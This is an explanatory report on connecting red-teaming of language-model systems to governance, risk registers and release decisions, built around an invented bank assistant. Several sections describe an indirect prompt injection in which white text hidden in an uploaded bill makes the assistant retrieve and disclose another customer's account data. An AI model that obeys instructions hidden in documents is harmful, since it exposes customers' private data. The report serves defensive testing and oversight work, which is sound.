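# Connecting AI security testing to governance in organisations that deploy language models

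## What security testers and AI governance staff each do

Organisations that build language models into their products usually divide responsibility for the risks between two groups of staff. Security testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before outsiders do. AI governance staff decide which uses of AI the organisation allows and on what conditions, and they keep the records that auditors and regulators ask for. A tester's findings have an effect only when somebody uses them to make a decision, such as delaying a launch or paying for a repair.

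A developer trains a model and supplies it to others. A deployer uses a model in a product or process, and deployers far outnumber developers. European law uses slightly different terms. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the EU AI Act's definitions, a "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, and a "downstream provider" integrates a model, its own or someone else's, into a system. One company can hold several of these roles at once.

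The example here is an invented bank that is a few weeks from launching a customer-service assistant. The bank rents a language model from a developer and builds the rest itself: the chat window, the standing instructions to the model, and a lookup tool that reads account records. Customers can upload a document, such as a disputed bill, and ask questions about it. A tester logs in as an ordinary customer and uploads a bill that contains an instruction in white text on a white background. The instruction is to look up a different account and include the details in the reply. On some attempts the assistant follows the instruction, and the tester reads another customer's data.

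The developer had probably tested the model before selling access to it, but had never seen this lookup tool or these records. The bank also cannot expect to pass responsibility back to the developer. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines in October 2026 that hold financial institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even when a third party built or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

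### What a security test involves

Security testing means deliberately trying to make a system fail or to misuse it. It includes penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into software and networks, and red teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries, or probe for harmful behaviour, to find failures before others do. The "red" comes from a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from that game through Cold War simulations to the US National Security Agency, which brought it to computer security in the 1980s.

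The term "red teaming" has since come to be used loosely. The glossary of the US standards institute, NIST, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* broadly as any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the system's developers. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, objects that people now apply the term to all kinds of AI testing, when red teaming is a single phase of a longer process.

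The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an open guide from a software-security foundation, describes that longer process. Testers first agree objectives and scope, including any compliance requirements. They study the model and its uses, list the likely attackers and points of entry, and write attack scenarios. Then they run the attacks, by hand or with tools, and document the weaknesses and the risk each poses. The organisation decides what to fix first, applies the fixes and works out the residual risk (the risk that remains after controls), and then the testers test again.

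The bank's testers would start with a standard set of known attacks and adapt it to the assistant, targeting account numbers, balances and addresses. OWASP AI Exchange advises them to send each attack along the route that real input takes, so that the bank's filters have a chance to catch it, and to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live service. It also recommends testing the parts around the model separately. If a search component returns records the user has no right to see, the component has failed, even if the model then declines to repeat them. The same check on the bank's lookup tool would show whether any session can retrieve any account. If so, the underlying fault is in the permissions, and the hidden sentence in the bill only exploited it.

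Much of this would be familiar to anyone who has tested a website. Three things would not.

Test results vary between runs because a model's output usually involves some chance. The same input may cause a data leak on one attempt and do nothing on the next. OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends that testers repeat each attack and report its success rate instead of a single pass or fail. It also warns against dismissing rare outcomes whose impact is high. Long conversations need separate tests because a safeguard that works on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

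Prompt injection attacks are also written in plain language. The text, often hidden in a document or web page, makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to stop. It gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains an invisible instruction for a screening system to approve it for interview. It contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which an intruder types database commands into a web form. Programmers can defeat SQL injection because a database can treat commands and data as separate things. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training it to prefer the operator's instructions reduces the problem without removing it. Filters for suspicious phrases do little, since an attacker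 can reword the request endlessly.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that risk owners should treat it as a residual risk. He puts more trust in limits outside the model. For the bank, that would mean a lookup tool that returns only the logged-in customer's records, whatever query the model sends. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) write in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that flaws in ordinary software tend to come from isolated mistakes that a small code change can correct, whereas many well-known AI weaknesses have no known fix, and the cause of a particular failure is often hard to explain. They add that conventional security has a few flaws of this kind too, and that defenders respond by layering safeguards to make attacks harder.

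The third difference is that a harmful output can occur without an attacker. A customer who asks an honest question about overdraft fees can get a wrong answer and lose money as a result.

### Security failures and behaviour failures

It helps to distinguish security failures from behaviour failures. In a security failure, someone obtains data or triggers an action without authorisation, as with the leaked account. In a behaviour failure, the system gives a harmful or misleading answer, whether or not anyone provoked it.

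Testers need different skills to judge data breaches and bad answers. A reply that contains another customer's address is always a breach, and a program can search the output for it. How serious a bad answer is depends on the setting. OWASP AI Exchange suggests asking whether a price that a chatbot misquotes would legally bind the company, or how easily a user could find the same dangerous content elsewhere. Sinha and colleagues note that traditional security testing concentrates on harm to organisations, and they advise teams to bring in psychologists or sociologists when they also test for harm to people's mental health.

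Evidence about one kind of failure does not always carry over to the other. Suppose the bank restricts the lookup tool and the leak disappears in every retest. The assistant will still misquote overdraft fees as often as before. Likewise, a thousand accurate replies to ordinary questions would give the bank no reason to think that a hidden instruction will fail. CSET points out that a red-teamed system is not necessarily both safe and secure. The two kinds of failure overlap, because prompt injection can cause either. The same white text, for example, could make the assistant give a customer a criminal's phone number as the bank's fraud line. A report stating only that the assistant "passed red teaming" is therefore of little use to the people who must approve the assistant.

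### What AI governance staff produce

AI governance is the set of policies, roles, reviews and records by which an organisation decides which AI uses it allows and on what conditions. The closely related compliance function is the staff who check and document that the organisation meets laws, standards and its own policies. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, as were more than 85% of those that also used AI. Much of this work falls to people who already had another job. The IAPP's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* reports that 68% of privacy professionals have taken on AI governance duties. They have experience of assessments and record-keeping, but not necessarily of attacks on software.

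Singapore's guidelines on AI risk management give a fair picture of what governance staff would produce at a bank. Under the draft, as described in Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*, the board and senior management must identify where the firm uses AI, assess how material each use is, keep an inventory, and hold AI use within the firm's risk appetite. Firms with material exposure should also have dedicated cross-departmental oversight. The final text, as reported in Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), calls for clear accountabilities and for risk controls throughout a system's life, in proportion to the risk. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements on oversight and risk-management systems apply from October 2027, and those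 on life-cycle controls apply a year later.

For the assistant, the inventory entry would name the model, its supplier, the data it can reach and the manager responsible. An impact assessment would then set out who the assistant could harm, how badly, and which safeguards are in place to prevent it. Altiorem's *AI governance behind the scenes* summarises research with more than 60 companies. They had trouble gathering information for these assessments, relied on what suppliers chose to disclose, and found it difficult to judge whether their safeguards worked. A security test can provide direct evidence of whether safeguards work, at least against the attacks the testers tried.

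Policies turn general commitments into rules, for example that the assistant may discuss an account only with its holder. Approvals are decisions to go ahead, with any conditions attached. Some organisations give approvals at a release gate, which a system may not pass until it meets stated conditions.

The risk register is the record that matters most here, because it is where a test finding and a business decision ought to meet. It lists the organisation's risks, each with a rating, an owner, a treatment and a review date. One of the definitions in NIST's *Risk Register*, another glossary entry, makes clear that the list includes risks the organisation has accepted as well as those it plans to remove. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, offer a template. Staff describe the risk as a short scenario, estimate its likelihood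 and its impact, and combine the two into an exposure rating:

exposure = likelihood × impact

They then record the response, its cost, the owner and the current status. The bank's scenario might read: "A person with a customer login hides an instruction in an uploaded document. The assistant's lookup tool, which has access to all accounts, retrieves another customer's record, and the bank discloses personal data." The owner might be the head of digital banking, and the response might be to restrict the tool.

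Whether the bank can tolerate that exposure depends on its risk appetite, the amount of risk its leadership has said it is willing to accept. Quinn and colleagues want leaders to turn that appetite into narrower limits that staff can measure. In their example, an appetite for email that works "during the large majority" of the day becomes a rule against interruptions of more than five minutes in core hours. The bank could easily write a rule that the assistant must never show one customer's data to another, but if David C is right, it could not meet that rule by relying on the model to follow instructions.

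### The path of a finding

A finding is a record of one weakness seen in a test and the conditions under which it appeared. Majumdar and colleagues argue that an organisation must track its findings, rank them by risk, act on them and check that the fixes cause no new problems, or its red teaming is only for show. Sinha and colleagues treat reporting as a joint duty. The testers demonstrate the weakness and argue fairly for its importance, and the organisation works with them on a remedy. For the bank's leaked account, this process has six steps, each with a usual point of failure.

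1. The tester records the finding: the uploaded bill, the exact hidden text, the model version, the tool's permissions, and how many attempts leaked data. Often only a screenshot of one successful run survives.

2. Testers and risk staff rate it, by how likely the attack is and how much harm it would do to customers and to the bank. The tester's "critical" may have no agreed equivalent on the scale that the risk staff use.

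3. Risk staff enter it in the register, with an owner, a treatment and a review date. Many findings never leave the engineers' ticket queue.

4. The people who approve the launch weigh it against the bank's risk appetite. They can delay, launch without document uploads, or sign a risk acceptance, which is a named person's decision to live with a known risk, usually until a set date. The finding tends to reach them after they have promised a launch date.

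5. Engineers restrict the lookup tool, and testers repeat the original attack along with variations on it. Teams commonly close the ticket when the change ships, without a retest.

6. The compliance function keeps the test record, the rating, the decision and the retest together as evidence, tied to the version of the assistant that went live. After the next change of model or prompt, the file describes a system that the bank no longer runs.

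## Why testing and governance are run separately

A security finding passes through several departments on the way from the tester's notes to the audit file, and most of the usual failures happen at the handovers between departments. Many organisations have no findings to hand over, because they have written rules for AI but nobody has yet tested their AI systems by attacking them.

### How far testing lags behind policy

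In 2026, the research and advisory firm IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed 113 chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives who run corporate security. According to IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), 66% of their organisations had a stand-alone AI policy, and 61% were aligning their work with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST. Only 16% used AI-specific red teaming and adversarial testing. About 71% had not yet tested their AI systems adversarially, and 37% said such testing was not currently a priority.

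Other technical safeguards were nearly as rare. About 31% of organisations logged and monitored prompts, 19% had defences against prompt injection, and 15% filtered the model's output. Paperwork was much more common, with 60% keeping a formal register of approved AI tools.

IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* puts the share of organisations that have tested their AI security at 29%, higher than the 16% figure. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure includes organisations that have run a test at some point, while the lower one counts those that use red teaming as a regular control. If so, about one organisation in eight has tested its AI security but does not do so regularly.

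With a sample of only 113, the 71% could be off by about eight points in either direction, even if IANS had chosen respondents at random. CISOs may also be unaware of tests that product teams ordered themselves. Much of IANS's discussion concerns workplace tools such as Microsoft's Copilot, so the untested group probably includes companies whose only use of language models is an off-the-shelf assistant for staff. Those companies have less to test than a bank that connects a model to its account records.

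The policy figure also needs care because it depends on what counts as a policy. *The AI Security Gap*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and risk professionals, reports that 38% of organisations have a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. The share was lower in *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025), a survey report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. In that survey, 26% of organisations had comprehensive AI security policies, and another 64% had partial guidelines or were still writing them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Governance* (2025). Many of the policies that IANS counted may therefore be short.

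According to the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), the Alliance surveyed 300 IT and security professionals online in summer 2025. Google commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, and the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

In that release, 70% of organisations with comprehensive policies had tried out AI as a tool for defenders, for example to investigate incidents, compared with 43% of those with partial policies. The question did not cover whether anyone had attacked the organisation's own AI systems, so the result does not show that good governance leads to more security testing of those systems.

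IANS's figures show that most organisations set up AI policy before AI testing. By the time testers arrive, governance staff have already designed their forms, committees and review dates without test results in mind. The figures alone don't show that testers and governance staff work separately, since a company with a policy and no tests may have no AI testers.

### Reporting lines

In the invented bank, the tester who found the leaked account reports to the CISO, and the person who keeps the risk register reports to the chief risk officer. The privacy office, which produced the impact assessment, reports to the general counsel. The assistant belongs to the head of digital banking. If the tester thinks the finding should delay the launch and the head of digital banking disagrees, the first person with authority over both may be the chief executive. Few testers will take a dispute that far.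 They are more likely to send a report while the launch goes ahead.

Surveys confirm that responsibility for AI is spread across teams, though they differ on which teams hold it. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of respondents said that security teams led the protection of AI. Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* reports that deployment was shared among dedicated AI teams, IT departments and cross-functional groups. In the 2024 edition of the survey, reported in TechRepublic's *Google Cloud/Cloud Security Alliance Report*, security teams had primary responsibility for deployment in 24% of organisations, IT departments in 21%, data science teams in 16% and dedicated AI teams in 13%. In most organisations, then, different people were responsible for protecting an AI system and for deploying it.

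A vendor's *2025 State of AI Security* survey, announced on Business Wire, gives different results on who owns AI security. Chief information officers came first at 29%, followed by chief data officers and infrastructure teams, with CISOs fourth at 14.5%. Question wording may explain some of the difference, and so may the choice of respondents, since security professionals will often name their own team when asked who protects AI. Neither survey is good enough to settle the matter, and either could match the arrangement at a given bank.

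New AI security teams tend to report to security leaders. In an undated guide for security leaders, Microsoft reports that 45% of survey respondents had a dedicated team for securing AI and another 35% planned one. More than six in ten said the team would report to a security decision-maker. Microsoft sells security products and recommends such teams, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

Testing and governance overlap in practice, because many security teams now have governance duties too. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers a survey of 536 IT and security practitioners run by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. SANS lists fourteen sponsors, including Google, Microsoft and several security vendors. About 76% of security teams had a role in governing their company's AI, up from 68% a year earlier. The share of organisations with a formal AI risk management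 programme rose only from 35% to 36%.

The most common activity for security teams in that role was security assessment and penetration testing, at 30%. Another 26% worked with IT and data teams on secure deployment, and only 19% developed risk frameworks and policies. Many security staff seem to be doing their old work under a governance title. One respondent said the role was to "Draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore."

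Bromiley also compares the practitioners with a separate group of 57 senior security leaders. Half of the leaders reported a formal programme, compared with 36% of practitioners who answered an identically worded question. He suggests that either the programmes exist mainly on paper or the two groups mean different things by "formal". The difference is only about eight of the 57 leaders, and the two groups may work at different companies, so it is only weak evidence of a problem. However, 44% of the leaders also said that their organisation was still in the early stages of writing AI governance policy, which supports his reading.

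Lagonsin (2026), in *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*, reports more results from the IANS survey of April and May 2026. Among CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years, 74% said their company had clearly defined who owned AI governance, compared with 40% of pessimists. The optimists were also more likely to control the budget for AI security (81% compared with 50%).

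A CISO's confidence does not show that the company acts on test findings, since a large budget could also explain it. The surveys give good evidence that reporting lines differ, but they do not compare how test findings are handled when testers and governance staff share a manager and when they do not. The harm from separate reporting lines is therefore a reasonable inference that the surveys have not tested.

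### Missing skills on both sides

Testers and compliance staff may not understand each other's work, even when they sit at neighbouring desks. The bank's tester might write, "Indirect prompt injection via upload, 14 of 50 attempts, tool scope unrestricted." A compliance officer may not recognise this as a likely breach of data protection law. The bank's policy might require "appropriate safeguards for personal data", but an engineer cannot tell from this what the lookup tool should be able to read.

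This cause has the most research behind it. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. "Responsible AI" here covers fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar aims. More than 120 of the studies found that practitioners often lacked the expertise or training for responsible AI work, even when it was their job.

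Data scientists and engineers often had no training in explaining fairness audit results to designers, managers and compliance staff. People with backgrounds in ethics, law and design had trouble turning policies into instructions that engineers could carry out. In interview studies from 2021 to 2024, many product managers and compliance professionals said they felt unprepared to explain governance goals in terms a development team could use.

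Poor understanding can also falsely reassure people. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then used the ones they picked to argue that a model was fair. A compliance officer could similarly read that an assistant resisted 400 attack prompts and conclude that it was secure, without realising that none of the prompts had been placed inside an uploaded document.

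Generative AI has made the problem worse. User researchers and policy officers told interviewers that these systems were harder to understand than earlier ones, which mostly sorted inputs into categories. Generative systems can give so many different answers that staff struggled even to define a fair one.

The review provides limited evidence about security testing. Most of its detailed examples concern fairness and explainability, and a fairness audit is a different task from an attack on a lookup tool. The shortage of shared skills probably extends to security, which needs its own specialist knowledge, but this is an extrapolation. Most studies on explaining models looked at technical staff, so compliance officers' views are less well documented. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work,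 and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of the evidence therefore comes from practitioners' own accounts of their jobs and colleagues.

There is also evidence of improvement. Deng and colleagues found that responsible-AI work before 2023 usually depended on individual enthusiasts. Later studies describe specialist roles, internal audits, and steering committees or oversight boards with members from several departments. Some practitioners now have documentation of model evaluations among their performance targets. The same literature reports unclear ownership of that documentation and a worry that it will become a compliance exercise, so having such committees and boards does not guarantee that anyone reads the test results.

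### Governance that grew out of privacy

The skills problem comes partly from where companies found their AI governance staff. Many gave the work to the privacy office, which already had assessment forms and kept records.

A privacy assessment covers what personal data a system uses, for what purpose, on what legal basis and for how long. These are sensible things to record about the bank's assistant, but they don't include the risk that a stranger might give it instructions by putting them in a bill. The form can therefore be complete and accurate without mentioning that risk, even if nobody hides or disputes it.

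Several results fit this account. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared how practitioners ranked responsible-AI concerns, and privacy came first in all four. Many European practitioners had first encountered the subject through the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 52% named data exposure as their top security concern, while 12% named damage to a model's integrity and 10% named data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). The Alliance concludes that many organisations treat AI security as an extension of existing privacy and governance frameworks and overlook threats specific to AI.

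The ranking alone does not prove that. Data exposure may well be the right thing to worry about most, since it is what the bank's tester found. But data exposure is a consequence, and an attack on the model can cause it. A privacy office that ranks exposure first could still be well placed to act on the finding if someone explained to its staff how the hidden text works. The privacy origins of AI governance are well documented, but their effect on what happens to test findings, though plausible, has had little direct study.

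### What testers report from inside companies

Surveys count policies and teams but provide little information about what happens when a tester reports bad news. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. The interviewees included testers inside technology companies, outsourced testers, engineers who tested as a second job, a product manager and university researchers. The first two interviews helped refine the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average.

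Testing usually came late. Eleven participants described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive rework and a missed deadline. Ren and colleagues call the result "organizational resistance".

One outsourced tester said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders, or "blue team", win to avoid a lot of trouble later. Another worked on weather-prediction software. His team reached the system's back end, paused the sensors that fed it and generated false reports of disasters. The leaders at first thought the false reports might be useful for promotion on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The tester said the fault lay in the system's architecture and the defenders had no way to repair it.

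A third participant tested an app that let users try on clothes and make-up virtually. Early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, and people at the company joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. These testers had an outside standard to support their case, unlike the weather team, which lost the argument.

Testers also tended to have little standing. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A junior tester can write an accurate report but cannot force a delay to a launch that a senior engineer wants.

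Some companies had connected testing closely to compliance, with poor results. One expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms that government agencies and internet-monitoring firms had compiled. He had to write prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a similar list, and each member watched for different words. They discussed only the terms on the list and had no broader goal.

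A compliance officer can file the results of a test like this as they are, but the test leaves out every harm that the list does not name. Ren and colleagues use the term "organizational mediocracy" for companies that settle for the minimum that regulators require. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her firm would not be the least compliant in AI safety, but would aim to be "the second least". She reasoned that violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single the firm out. The keyword lists suggest that closer ties between testers and compliance staff do not always help, since they can narrow the test to whatever the rules already mention.

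The third pattern, "organizational inertia", comes from familiarity. One researcher said that testers who knew how a model had been trained let that knowledge guide where they looked for faults, and became less creative. Elsewhere, a manager assumed that engineers would have fixed any attacks already described online and told testers not to use them, which ruled out a basic check of that assumption.

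Some accounts were more encouraging. A team that tested a psychological therapy system offered support to users who showed signs of distress and brought in a human counsellor when the AI was not enough. Two participants said that university testers often reported their findings directly to the regulators of the models concerned, and that companies mostly avoided doing so. In several organisations, the same people attacked a system and recommended repairs, so testers were not always cut off from engineers.

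Seventeen interviews in one country can show that these things happen and how, but not how often. Ren and colleagues recruited some participants through others, so several may have had similar experiences. More than half had under a year's experience of red teaming. The study has no accounts from the managers who gave the hints or the compliance staff who handed out the lists. The lists of sensitive terms also reflect how China regulates online content, so a bank in London or Singapore would not receive one.

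Launch pressure is less likely to be peculiar to China, because earlier research cited by Ren and colleagues found that staff on AI ethics teams struggled to put ethics first when a product launch was near. The larger review by Deng and colleagues is of limited use for checking the other findings, since only nine of its 161 studies included participants from Asia. Both works describe people who knew about a problem but lacked the position, time or support to get it fixed.

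### Flaws, use cases and calendars

Testers and governance staff also count different things. Testers count flaws, such as a lookup tool that returns any customer's record, while governance staff count use cases, such as "customer-service assistant, retail banking". Flaws and use cases do not match one to one. If the bank's call-centre staff use a second assistant with the same lookup tool, a single flaw affects two use cases. Testers might also find forty flaws in the customer-service assistant in its first year.

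Without a link between the lists, each group can do its job correctly and still miss the other's information. An engineer who fixes the flaw in the ticket system has no reason to open the entry for the call-centre assistant. A governance officer who reviews that entry sees an approved tool and a named owner. IANS found that 60% of organisations keep a register of approved AI tools, which shows that governance staff often organise their records by tool or use. That figure doesn't show how many registers link to test results. The mismatch follows from how the two jobs work, but its effects have not been measured.

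Timing seems to be a simpler reason for the separation. Engineers can change an assistant's instructions in an afternoon, and the model's supplier may release a new version at any time, while a governance committee might review each use case once a year. Adrian Sanabria, an adviser quoted by IANS, wants companies to automate red teaming and run it on every deployment. His proposal includes regression testing, which repeats old tests to check that a change has not brought back an old fault. A committee that meets annually could not keep up with the results.

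Some evidence suggests that governance records go out of date. Only 23% of the organisations in the IANS survey periodically audited or recertified their inventory of AI tools. Practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found it hard to keep documents current while models changed quickly.

The evidence that testers move fast is weaker, and testing on every change is more a recommended practice than a common one. IANS itself notes that red teaming has yet to become a repeatable part of development. Bromiley describes security assessments as snapshots that cannot show how a model behaves between evaluations. Eleven of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

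In an ordinary company, testing and governance reviews happen occasionally and on different dates. The bank's privacy office might complete its impact assessment in March, when the assistant is still a proposal with no access to accounts. Engineers add the lookup tool in June, the tester finds the leak in September, and the assistant launches in October. The privacy office doesn't look at the assessment again until the following March. This timing problem has more to do with the two groups' independent schedules than with how fast the testers work.

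### Legal worry about written findings

A written finding is evidence that the organisation knew about a weakness. If the bank launches without repairing the lookup tool and a customer later sues over a leaked record, the tester's dated report, with its count of successful attempts, would help the customer argue that the bank ignored a warning.

A cautious lawyer could reduce that exposure in several ways. The bank could commission the test through its lawyers, hoping that legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with them, will cover the report. It could limit the report to a few named people, or ask testers to give their conclusions in a meeting and write down only the agreed fixes. Any of these makes it harder for the finding to reach a risk register that dozens of people can read. The register might then contain a vague line about "AI security issues", without the test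 conditions or a specific finding to retest.

There is little direct evidence for this cause. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work on how reputational risk discourages companies from disclosing red-teaming results, but that concerns disclosure to the public, not sharing reports between departments. The pressure their own participants described came from bosses, clients and product leaders, who worried about rework and delay. It is not known how often lawyers restrict test reports on AI systems.

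Legal risk also gives the bank a reason to connect the test report to a decision. The same paperwork helps its defence if it shows that the bank rated the finding, restricted the tool and retested it. A lawyer has most reason to fear a finding with no recorded response. But a lawyer who doubts that anyone will respond may prefer to have no report at all.

### Separation by design

Some of the separation is deliberate. Banks and many other large companies organise risk management in "three lines", which keep the people who manage a risk apart from those who oversee it and those who audit it. The first line delivers the product and manages its risks day to day. At the bank, these are the head of digital banking and the engineers. The second line consists of risk and compliance staff, who set the rules, advise on them and challenge the first line's decisions. The third line, internal audit,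 checks the work of both and reports to the board.

Testing and governance are run separately to avoid conflicts of interest. The head of digital banking may earn a bonus for launching on time, so they should not be the only person who rates the risk of doing so. Auditors who helped design the approval process would later have to judge their own work. The people in charge of a test can also have a stake in its result, as in the case of the outsourced tester whose boss wanted the defenders to win.

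Security testers can work in any of the three lines. A team that works for the engineers and tests their changes belongs to the first. Testers under a CISO who sets security policy for the whole bank are closer to the second, and a contractor hired by internal audit to test a sample of systems serves the third. The bank may have all three groups, and each reports to its own line and may be unaware that another has already tested the assistant.

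The Three Lines Model requires less separation than companies often build. The current version, published in 2020 by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, allows an organisation to combine first-line and second-line roles. Its strictest independence requirement applies to internal audit, but even there independence does not mean isolation, and auditors are expected to have regular contact with management. Banking supervisors also expect an independent risk function, so a bank has less freedom to combine roles than a retailer. Even so, risk staff who must reach their own judgement can still read a tester's report.

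The three lines differ from the other causes because their separation is intended and serves a purpose that a joint programme would have to protect. The separation may also make companies lose findings, but this is untested. The model assigns responsibility for managing, overseeing and auditing a risk, but it does not name a person to pass a particular finding from one line to the next. At the bank, the tester may assume that the head of digital banking has told the risk staff about the leaked account, while the risk staff assume that the CISO would have told them about any serious finding.

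## What a test must record before others can use it

Suppose the bank's tester does report the leaked account to the head of digital banking, who owns the risk, but writes only "we broke the assistant". The head has to decide whether to launch the assistant, delay it or switch off document uploads. The message doesn't help with that decision, because it would be just as true if the tester had needed an administrator's password or if the leak had happened once in ten thousand attempts.

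A usable record lets someone who was not at the test judge how easy the attack is and how much harm it does. The tester's first note gave some of this information, recording 14 leaks in 50 attempts with the lookup tool unrestricted. If engineers then add a filter for hidden text in uploads and the tester attacks again, the new record might read as follows.

| What to record | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
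| System version and configuration | Release candidate 3; the supplier's model and its version number; standing instructions of 2 September; hidden-text filter on; lookup tool able to read every account |
| Attacker's assumed access | An ordinary customer login and one other customer's account number; no help from staff |
| Number of attempts | 200, made up of 20 wordings of the hidden instruction, ten times each, in a new session each time |
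| How the tester judged success | The reply contains any detail from a dummy customer record planted for the test |
| Harm reached | Six replies disclosed the dummy customer's name, address and balance; no money moved |
| Decision the test informs | Whether uploads go live at launch; any leak keeps them off until engineers restrict the lookup tool |

Each entry in the test record can change the decision. Anyone can get a customer login by opening an account, so far more people can attempt an attack that needs only that login than one that needs a staff password. If an engineer turns the filter off next month, the test result of six leaks in 200 will no longer describe the live service.

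Published test results often lack basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on advanced models, Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outputs and the exact number of trials. Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields for tests that find nothing. Most are statistical, and a bank could start with the six above.

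### Testing the system that customers will use

The easiest test is of the rented model by itself, through the supplier's interface, but it cannot reproduce the leak. The model alone has no accounts to read, so it cannot retrieve another customer's balance however many times the tester asks. The leak requires the upload feature, the lookup tool and the tool's permissions, which this test leaves out.

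Majumdar and colleagues call tests of the model "micro-level" red teaming and tests of the whole system, from first proposal to retirement, "macro-level". They argue that current practice focuses too much on the model. Anthropic's results for its Claude Opus 4.6 model, as reported by VentureBeat, show how much the setting can matter. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one attempt had succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A bank that read only the coding result would learn little about the risk in an assistant that opens customers' documents.

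Scope also depends on which harms the testers look for. A tester who has not seen the bank's impact assessment will probably start from a public list of attacks, and may spend a week trying to make the assistant insult people or explain how to pick a lock. If the assessment ranks disclosure of account data first and wrong advice to customers in debt second, the tester's report would cover harms the bank had not ranked, and the risk staff would have no register entry to attach it to. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) make a similar point in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, where they say the attack success rate for a banking chatbot can mislead unless the attacks fall within banking and finance.

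One remedy is for testers and governance staff to write the scope together. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) proposes a "Context Brief" that sets out the people affected, the likely uses, the decisions ahead (such as whether a pilot goes forward) and the evidence each decision needs. It then links each concern to something a tester can observe. For the bank, "customers' data stays private" would become "no reply contains a detail from an account other than the user's own".

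But an impact assessment should not be the only guide. The bank's assessment predates the lookup tool, so a test limited to that assessment could have missed the leak, just as the Chinese testers' keyword lists missed any harm that was not listed. It seems sensible to reserve some testing time for attacks the testers choose themselves. Majumdar and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the deployment to guide the tests, and reassessing the risks when new weaknesses are found.

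### Naming the decision in advance

Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming without follow-up is only for show, but they don't expect an organisation to fix everything its testers find, so deciding to accept a weakness can also be a proper outcome. They argue from the history of red teaming and from systems theory, and they don't measure whether organisations that follow up their findings have fewer incidents. Their reasoning is still persuasive for a deployer, because a bank gains little from knowing about a leak if that knowledge doesn't affect anyone's decisions.

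In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on how to evaluate AI and condensed their 730 recommendations into a reporting checklist. One item, "decision linkage", covers which concrete decisions a result informs and which outcomes would trigger action, such as holding back a release, redesigning the system or monitoring it more closely.

The bank would therefore write the last line of the table before the test starts. The tester then knows that a single leak is enough to keep uploads off, and can stop early or move on to another attack. The head of digital banking has also agreed to the consequence before seeing the result, when explaining a leak away is less tempting. If the threshold were a rate, the tester would need enough attempts to measure it.

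Reuel and colleagues also built a tool that collects published results and shows what is missing. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Of about 50,000 results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as how much randomness the model used or how long its answers could be. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outside group had published results. The outside groups gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

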